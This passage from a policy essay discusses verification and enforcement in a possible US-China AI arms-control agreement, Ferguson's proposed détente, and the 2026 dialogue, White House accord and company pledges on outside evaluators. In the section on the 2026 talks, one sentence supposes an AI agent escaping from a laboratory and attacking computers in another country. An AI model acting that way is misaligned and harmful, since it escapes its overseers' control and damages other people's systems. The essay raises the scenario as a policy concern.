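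The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Its weapons laboratories were hard to tell from civilian ones. AI is more like this case than like missiles, so an AI treaty that relied on promises would be dangerous.

None of this establishes what China intends. Its intentions matter much less if the checks are good enough for other countries to catch any cheating in time to respond. If the checks are too weak, even an honest government may cheat because it suspects its rival of cheating. Dodge and Hochberg consider adequate checks almost impossible, and most of their case depends on that judgement. Their case also depends on enforcement, since catching a violation achieves little if nobody acts on it.

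The Chinese government has called for cooperation on AI, but on terms that would not hold China back. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry published in October 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through unilateral coercion, a clear reference to American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan calls for risk assessments, safety testing and sharing information about threats, but does not propose foreign inspections or a ceiling on capabilities.

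China's security officials also treat AI as something to guard. In the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for more work on preventing risks from frontier technologies and for special protection of "national strategic assets". His comments suggest some worry about the technology itself, but China does not sound ready to open its laboratories to inspectors. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposed organisation as a way for Beijing to write the rules. They may be right, and China may also be sincerely worried about losing control of AI.

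### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Dodge and Hochberg. He wants the United States and China to agree on a détente (the term for the easing of Cold War tensions in the 1970s) centred on AI arms control. The two countries would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from spreading to others. American companies would also agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

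Ferguson's main argument is that a large American lead is dangerous for the United States too. Mythos found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old, and China had nothing like it. He thinks Xi Jinping could reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack and decide to act first. The most likely move would be to take control of the waters around Taiwan and of access to TSMC's chips. China might begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports, which would leave the United States to decide whether to fight.

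Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviet Union did not want to discuss limits until it had caught up, but he argues that China needs talks now because it is behind and vulnerable to American action. This explains why China might want reassurance, but not why it would accept a limit that left it behind. An agreement to stop at Mythos would be even worse for China if only the United States had a model that capable.

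Negotiators would also have to work very fast. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Counting from April 2026, when the company disclosed the model, that means between October 2026 and October 2027, so a treaty would have to be finished by the end of that period. Ferguson doesn't explain how either country would check the other. His case is persuasive as a warning about what a frightened rival might do, but much less persuasive as a design for a treaty.

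### The talks and pledges of 2026

Washington and Beijing have begun with a much smaller step than a limit on AI. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the following day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November. The incident channel does not limit what either country may build, but it could be useful if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation.

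On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for the risks. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding. The same day he promised never to "stifle" AI.

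Two of these companies had already gone further. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

Resident evaluators are the closest thing yet to whole-lab inspection, but they would come from outside organisations, not a rival government. Companies can also abandon their commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

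If Baker is right about how verification develops, even these modest arrangements could matter. Outside evaluators could find out which records they need, and companies could learn whether they can share those records without giving away secrets. But the IAEA's first inspections rested on agreements with governments, and the American pledges don't bind Chinese companies. For the pledges to lead to a treaty system, China would have to accept similar evaluators, and both governments would have to trust their reports.
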